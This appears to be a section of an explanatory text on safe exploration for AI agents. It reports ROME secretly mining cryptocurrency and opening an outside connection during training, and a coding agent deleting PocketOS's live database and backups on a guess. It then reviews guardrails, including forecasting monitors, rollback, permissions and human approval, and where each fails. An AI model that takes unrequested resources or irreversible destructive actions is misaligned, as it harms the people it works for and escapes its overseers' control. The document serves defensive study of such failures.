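*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes an incident during training. A cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the times of the alerts matched episodes in the training logs in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

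ROME's training tasks came with tests that checked the agent's work. Such tests measure whether code works, but not what else the agent did with the machine, so they have the same weakness as a cost signal that omits a harm. A firewall separate from the training process raised the alarm.

The team responded by building tasks with hidden security hazards and training on examples of handling them safely. It also tightened the agent's restrictions, according to Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Neither the team nor Alibaba, with which it is affiliated, immediately answered Axios's questions. It is unclear which model was responsible. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* noted that the report's wording suggests it was ROME itself, but that the account appears in the section on training data rather than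 the one on the training pipeline.

The other incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. He said that a coding agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live database and its backups. The agent's access token had much broader permissions than Crane realized, and the provider's system didn't require confirmation before deleting the volume.

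Crane also published the agent's explanation, which described a guess that the deletion would affect only a test copy. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but safe exploration is meant to prevent agents from acting on untested guesses like this one.

The cloud provider, Railway, confirmed the main events. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions through its API took effect at once, while those made on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Abdelwahab adds that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently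 complete.

### Forecasting consequences in words

Many guardrails check only whether an action looks dangerous now. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this isn't enough. To get a project running, an agent changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project then works, but other services that need the old version break, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system.

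Their guardrail, SafePred, uses a language model as a world model that makes its predictions in words:

1. A language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model reads a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts the next screen and the action's longer-term effect on the task, including any obstacle that can't be removed later.
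3. The world model lists the policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives the predicted risks and has to revise its action and its plan.

The longer-term forecast is a single judgment rather than a step-by-step simulation, because errors would build up with each step, as they do in world models that predict images.

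Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o. OS-Harm is a set of desktop tasks, and WASP tests whether web agents follow instructions that attackers planted in web pages.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
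| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred's largest gain was against planted instructions, which Chen and colleagues classify as a short-term risk. The results provide less evidence about delayed harm. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unguarded agent already followed the policies 93.2% of the time, and SafePred raised this to 100%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, so the improvement would be three tasks. General safety instructions also raised compliance to 100%, but the agent then completed only 2.3% of the tasks.

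SafePred still needs a list of harms. Chen and colleagues concluded from its failures that such a guardrail is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its policies. A policy list that didn't mention cryptocurrency or the use of computing resources might not have covered ROME's mining.

### A smaller forecaster

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecasts with a small recurrent neural network that updates a fixed-size latent code after every step. A language model converts each step's text into numbers but doesn't write predictions. The method resembles the latent safety filters for robots, with tool calls in place of camera images.

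DreamGuard is designed for harm that builds up gradually. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they publish confidential data. From the predicted next code, DreamGuard calculates one score for immediate danger and another for accumulating risk. The second score learns from recorded runs in which a label marks the first hazardous step. A step that comes k steps before the hazard, up to a fixed limit, gets the training value

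exp(−(k − 1)/ρ),

where ρ controls how fast the value falls. If ρ is 2, the values one to four steps before the hazard are 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. Like Recovery RL's critic, DreamGuard therefore needs labelled failures.

Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds by conformal prediction on safe runs. As with UNISafe, this limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risks build gradually, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. It had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones. When it guarded a working agent built on GPT-5.1, the safety rate was 72.9% and the utility rate on harmless tasks was 90.4%,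 the best balance among the guardrails compared. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on average.

Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on their benchmarks, where each check took between 7 and 19 seconds. On SafetyDrift, it caught 37% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 44% of safe ones, so it was no better than chance. Lin and colleagues developed a competing method, so their test deserves some caution, but the gap between their results and SafePred's original ones suggests that the original results depend heavily on the benchmark and the policies.

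### When forecasts can block actions

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared how agents behaved on digital tasks without forecasts, with forecasts they could request as advice, and with forecasts that could block an action. The tasks had a safety score from 0 to 100, which fell when an agent exceeded its limits on tools, resources or the flow of information.

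| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: blocking forecast | Task completion: no forecast | Task completion: blocking forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |

Blocking helped all four agents, but by very different amounts, and two of them completed noticeably less of their tasks. The smallest gain, 2.7 points for Gemini-3.7-Flash, may be partly chance, because Qwen3.5-27B's scores without forecasts varied by 2 points across three sets of runs (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8). In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but lowered it for the other three agents.

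Blocking also used more tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Averaged over the agents, a digital task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts and 850,000 with blocking, or 6.3 times as many.

Advice helped little. Agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of digital runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the change corrected an unsafe action at most 20% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score fell to 73.4. In one run, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further.

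Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts by giving seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and having them predict whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. Many models had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, a forecaster that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate and misses all 50. Several models also detected fewer risks beyond the first action, partly because forecasting further ahead is harder. A forecast three actions ahead requires predicting what the agent will do as well as how the environment will respond.

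Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the forecasts. With Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced the forecaster's explanation with unrelated text but kept its verdict on whether to block the action. The safety score rose from 85.1 to about 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to about 71.9. This suggests that blocking produced most of the safety gain and that the explanations mainly helped the agent finish its work.

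Reversing the verdicts as well made the guardrail tend to block the actions that the forecaster rated safe. This gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, like the agent that waits forever in the Heaven or Hell problem.

In another test, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the observed result in place of the forecast. The safety score was 84.7 and task completion was 78.3, both no better than with ordinary forecasts. The agents still broke rules later in their runs, so accurate information about the next step didn't make the whole run safe.

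### Copies and rollback

Other safeguards work without predicting what an action will do. A sandbox, for example, confines an agent's commands to an isolated part of a computer. The agent can experiment there, and the sandbox can provide the resets that much of learning theory assumes.

Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, adds snapshots of the sandbox's files and running programs between actions, and the agent or its user can return to any of them. An agent can also start several copies from one snapshot and try a different action in each, so in the Heaven or Hell problem it could try both actions and keep the copy that reached Heaven. An agent that used snapshots to retry parts of a *Mario* game scored 15 times as much as one without them. In system and database administration tasks, Planarian added only 1% to 3% to the completion time.

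*Learning to Undo* (2025) had already combined rollback with an estimate of reversibility in ordinary reinforcement learning, and it reports over 99% fewer catastrophic actions. A language-model agent needs an extra step because its conversation history may still describe changes that the rollback undid. Planarian therefore gives the agent a description of the state it has returned to and what went wrong before, so it can avoid repeating the mistake.

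Remote services are harder to restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore. For services it supports, Planarian records compensating actions, such as writing the original values back into a database. This works only if the service offers a suitable operation.

Rollback can also cause harm. Suppose an agent edits a shared file, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy. This returns the file to its original state but deletes the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with files and databases. A method that merged the two versions preserved later edits if they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety has a similar gap.

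A sandbox also protects only what lies outside a boundary that actually holds. ROME's team had intended to confine its agent to one.

### Permissions and delays

Narrow permissions, like a pre-shield, remove actions from the agent's choices. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, a policy language for limiting each tool call to the access it needs. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and the token in the PocketOS incident covered the whole account. A token limited to one project would have protected the company's other projects, and one limited to a test environment would have protected the live database.

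Permissions are practical on an ordinary computer because setting them only requires deciding what the task needs, while a shield requires a model of where each action leads. The lack of such a model also makes permissions crude. An agent with permission to edit customer records can still enter the wrong address in every one of them.

Delayed deletion guarantees that a deletion can be undone for a limited time. On Railway, a deleted database can be recovered for 48 hours, whatever the agent expected the command to do, so the deletion is not a trap during that time. But somebody has to notice the loss before the 48 hours end. If noticing takes 24 hours on average and is equally likely in each hour that the loss remains unnoticed, about 14% of losses go unnoticed for more than 48 hours. The delay has the same weakness as a probabilistic shield with a short lookahead. In a Railway support thread,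 *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, an employee told a customer that a deleted project could not be recovered because the 48 hours had passed.

### Asking a person first

Human approval carries over the supervisor from *Trial without Error*, who can block only the dangers that a person recognizes in time.

Approval also takes a lot of time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and counted 1,904 points where the software would have asked a person for approval, or about 1.6 per run. At 30 seconds per request, a company with 10,000 runs a day would need about 131 hours of review daily. The rules flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule that asked before any change flagged 18. The rules caught the other 11 only because they treated web pages the agent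 had read as a possible source of danger.

The theorems on how an agent can ask a person for help less often require a measure of distance that reflects danger, and nobody has one for commands that differ by one character. Railway reduces the work more conventionally, by collecting proposed changes into a list that a person can review before any take effect.

### Messages, money and people

None of these measures can undo an effect that has reached other people. Deleting a sent message doesn't make its readers forget it, so Waghmare and Sufi keep actions like sending a message in their most severe class even when the software has a delete button. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for agent security, recommends saving a copy before every destructive action on the local system and requiring human approval for irreversible actions outside it, which can include sending emails and publishing posts.

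Money is partly recoverable. A spending limit works like the budget in a constrained MDP, and if the payment system enforces it, it holds without any forecast. A $100 limit caps the direct loss at $100, but the purchase could do far more damage, for example if the agent cancels a domain name and pays to register the wrong one. A refund returns the price but may not reverse the consequences of the purchase. In ROME's case, no rollback could recover the processor time that the agent had used for mining.

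PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Rental companies used the software for reservations, payments and tracking their cars. Restoring the database brought back their records but couldn't undo any trips customers had missed.

A person asked to approve an email or a reservation cancellation has to predict how it will affect the people who receive it. Sandboxes, permissions and delays make such predictions unnecessary only if an action's effects stay inside systems that somebody can restore.
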